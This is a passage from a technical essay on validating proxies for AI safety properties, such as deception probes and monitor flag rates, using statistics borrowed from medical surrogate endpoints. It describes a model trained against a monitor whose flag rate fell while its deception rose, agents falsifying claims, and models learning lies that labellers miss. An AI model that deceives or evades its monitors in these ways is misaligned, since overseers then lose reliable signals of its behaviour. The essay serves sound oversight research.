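| SFT on sales conversations | +4 | +3 | +3.3 |
| GRPO with the monitor in the reward | −10 | +6 | −7.1 |

The first four methods lie close to the line

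change in deception = 0.729 × change in flag rate + 0.143,

with an R² of 0.99. Leaving out any one of them and predicting it from the other three gives an error of at most one point. The developer would have good reason to trust the proxy for methods like these.

For the GRPO model, the line predicts that deception will fall by 7.1 points, but it rises by 6. A prediction interval doesn't prevent this mistake. Hughes and colleagues recommend prediction intervals for surrogates because the intervals give the likely range of results in new, similar trials. Here the 95% interval runs from −10.2 to −4.1, so the developer would be confident of an improvement. But the interval accounts only for variation among methods like the first four, and GRPO with the monitor in the reward is a different kind of method.

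Refitting the line to all five methods doesn't solve the problem either. R² falls to 0.17, and the new line fits the other four methods worse than before and still predicts that the GRPO run reduced deception, by 3.2 points. It makes more sense to keep the first line for the first four methods and stop using the flag rate for models trained against the monitor until the developer has tested more of them.

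The developer should first check that the fifth result isn't noise. With 100 audited answers from each model, the increase from 15% to 21% has a standard error of 5.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 answers from each, the standard error is 1.7 points. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials with a valid surrogate, and the trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on the surrogate but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. A single trial that detects only the effect on the surrogate therefore doesn't prove that the surrogate is invalid, though a clear effect on deaths in the wrong direction would be stronger evidence against it.

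### Noise and the size of the improvement

Noise also weakens the measured relation between proxy and outcome across methods. Schultzberg shows that, with enough interventions, the expected R² is the true R² multiplied by the reliabilities of the two measurements. A measurement's reliability is the share of the variation among its measured changes that reflects real differences. If the true R² is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the measured R² will be about 0.24, and a developer might reject a useful proxy. Subtracting the known sampling variance from the measured variance corrects for this, though the corrected estimate can still be far off when there are few interventions.

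A developer also needs to know how much the proxy has to improve before the improvement is safe to rely on. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. In Schultzberg's main invented example, with a true R² of 0.6, the test score has to rise by 2.94 points before the risk that the change does no good, or does harm, falls to 10%. Only 14% of changes clear that threshold. The developer would reject another 6% because their scores fell far enough, and test the remaining 80% directly.

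The same calculation can rule out a proxy entirely. Schultzberg applied it to 183 headline changes from the news site Upworthy, using a language model's rating of how informative each headline was as the proxy and readers' clicks as the outcome. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was 0.023. The rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale before it could replace an experiment, so every headline still needed one. The proxy's failure isn't surprising, since informative headlines need not attract clicks, but the method detected it without anyone having to assume it.

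### Reporting sign, ranking and threshold separately

R² doesn't show the direction of a relation. If deception rose by exactly as much as the flag rate fell under every method, R² would be 1 and the proxy would be perfectly inverted. The developer therefore has to report, for each method, whether the proxy and the property moved in the same direction.

An average over methods can also hide a reversal. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures meant to predict how well an image classifier performs on new images. The researchers compared pairs of training setups that differed in one respect, such as the number of layers or the amount of training data, and checked whether each measure predicted which setup would do better. Some measures did well on average, but every one of them was wrong in every training run for at least one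 pair of setups. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a measure by its worst case and then find out which kinds of change cause the failures. For example, most measures did well when the amount of data changed, but none was reliable when the number of layers changed.

Even when a proxy's sign is right, the developer has to check the ranking of answers and the cut-off within each changed model. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases in which an agent had falsified something when the cut-off was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

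### Which safeguards catch which failure

When a proxy fails for some method, further tests can help find the cause. Studies described in the earlier sections used most of these tests.

| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe on labelled answers from the changed model | A shifted threshold, or a weaker or reversed ranking | The reason for the failure |
| Refit probe | Whether the information is still in the activations | Whether the model acts on it |
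| Held-out probe, kept out of training | Evasion of the particular probe used in training | Blind spots that both probes share |
| Control probe for an unrelated property | A general change in the activations | Changes in how later layers use them |
| Comparison run without the suspected pressure | Whether the pressure caused the change | Chance differences between two runs |
| Models with a known history or behaviour | Measures that give wrong results | Misconduct that arises in other ways |

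If a frozen probe fails but a refit probe works, the information has moved or the cut-off no longer fits, and a new probe may be enough. If both fail, a control probe helps to show whether training disturbed the activations generally or specifically affected the safety-related information. Applying these tests to the request probe would not have found the fault in the robbery case, which appeared only in the model's behavior.

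A probe can also pass all of these checks by responding to wording. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, describes a test for this in which every answer is honest but has features that often accompany deception, such as sarcasm or reciting a false statement. Published deception probes often flagged these honest answers. Training that changes how often a model is sarcastic could therefore change how often such a probe flags it, even if the model's honesty stays the same.

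### Adding or removing a direction

A proxy that causes the safety property should survive more interventions than one that merely accompanies it. For a linear probe, researchers can test for a causal role by editing activations along the probe's direction. Let v be that direction, scaled to length 1. They can add a multiple of v to the activations h, or remove the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v) v.

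If a refusal probe detects something the model uses to refuse, adding v should make refusals more common and removing v should make them rarer. Adding v is the weaker test, because a large enough push in a direction the model doesn't normally use may still change its behaviour.

A direction that detects a behaviour well can still fail the removal test. In informal experiments posted on forums in 2026, removing a direction that detected refusals well in a Gemma-2 model made refusals 3 percentage points more common. Another probe seemed to detect perfectly (AUROC 1.00) whether a model believed it was being monitored, but it had apparently learned to detect a single tag in the prompts. Deleting that tag reduced the AUROC to 0.50, and removing the probe's direction left the behaviour in place.

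A small example explains how removal can have the wrong sign. Suppose h has two parts, a signal that makes the model refuse and a measure of how formal the request is, which has no effect on refusal. If the harmful requests in the training examples happen to be formal, the difference between the group averages might give v = (0.6, 0.8), which depends more on formality than on the refusal signal. Now take a harmful but very informal request with h = (1, −2). Then h · v is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and removing the direction gives

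h′ = (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2).

The refusal signal has risen from 1 to 1.6, so the model becomes more likely to refuse.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far a truth probe and a model depend on the same features. They studied a Gemma model instructed to answer factual questions wrongly, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations down into thousands of features. Of the 100 features that most influenced the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing 16 features that the probe and the model shared changed 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every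 time, so the changes weren't a sign that it had broken down.

When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, with 12% for shared features and 8.5% for those important only to the probe. Removing shared features mostly turned "True" answers into "False", whatever the right answer was, so it didn't make the model more honest.

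*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) raises a serious objection to removing a single direction. A model may store the same information twice, as in h = (y, y). If a probe reads only the first copy, removing that copy disables the probe, but a refit probe can read the second copy, and so can the model. In Jiang's experiments on small models that tracked simple patterns, such as whether a string contained an odd number of ones, refit probes recovered their original accuracy in every case checked. So when removing a direction has no effect, the model may still be using the information through another copy. A large effect doesn't prove that the model needs the information either, because the model may just depend on the copy that researchers removed.

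Jiang instead fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. Jiang then compares the damage to the model with the damage from removing equally many random directions, since removing enough directions of any kind will harm a model. On two of the tasks, removing one direction had lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which alone would have suggested that they did not use the information. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 4% for random directions.

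The stronger test has so far worked best in very small models. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, only 4 of 16 attempts removed all the information that linear probes could read, and non-linear information may remain even when they succeed. A causal test also applies only to the model as tested, since later training may change how the model uses a direction. A probe that fails the test can still be useful. *Position* points out that a failed attempt to steer a model weakens claims about causes but doesn't refute a feature's value for detection.

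### Limits of the procedure

The number of interventions tested is usually what limits validation most. Suppose a developer picks five training methods at random from a class, and the proxy moves in the right direction for all five. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the proxy inverts for fewer than about 45% of methods in the class, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 methods with no inversions. Few developers will train that many models for a validation study, and in practice they don't choose the methods at random.

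Medical researchers also have too few trials, especially when a surrogate's validity may depend on the type of treatment. Poad, Khan and colleagues (2022) investigated this possibility in *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* proposes statistical models that use data from other treatment classes to inform the estimate for each class, giving less weight to classes that look distinctly different. AI developers could pool results from SFT and DPO in this way. But the estimate for a class with no data of its own would depend entirely on the other classes, which is risky for the kind of method most likely to behave differently.

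Measuring the safety property also takes a lot of work, particularly for rare misconduct or lies that only experts can recognise, so developers will be tempted to stop once the proxy seems reliable. Schultzberg warns that if only doubtful cases get a full test, nobody measures the outcome in the cases the proxy has passed, and the proxy could stop predicting the outcome there without anyone noticing. Schultzberg proposes fully testing a random sample of the passed cases as well.

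Refitting a probe still requires correctly labelled answers from the changed model. If training has taught the model to lie in ways that the labellers don't recognise, they will label those lies as honest, and the new probe will learn to classify them as honest too.

Finally, a validation can go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 between treatment effects on time to disease progression and effects on survival, based on 10 trials from a period with few other treatments. A later analysis of 22 trials gave 0.46, probably partly because patients could by then receive other effective drugs after their cancer progressed. Buyse and colleagues also warn that results from older drugs may not apply to one with a new mechanism. Similarly, a developer's data can't include training methods that haven't been invented yet, so the first models trained with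 a new method will need a full audit, however well the proxy has done before.
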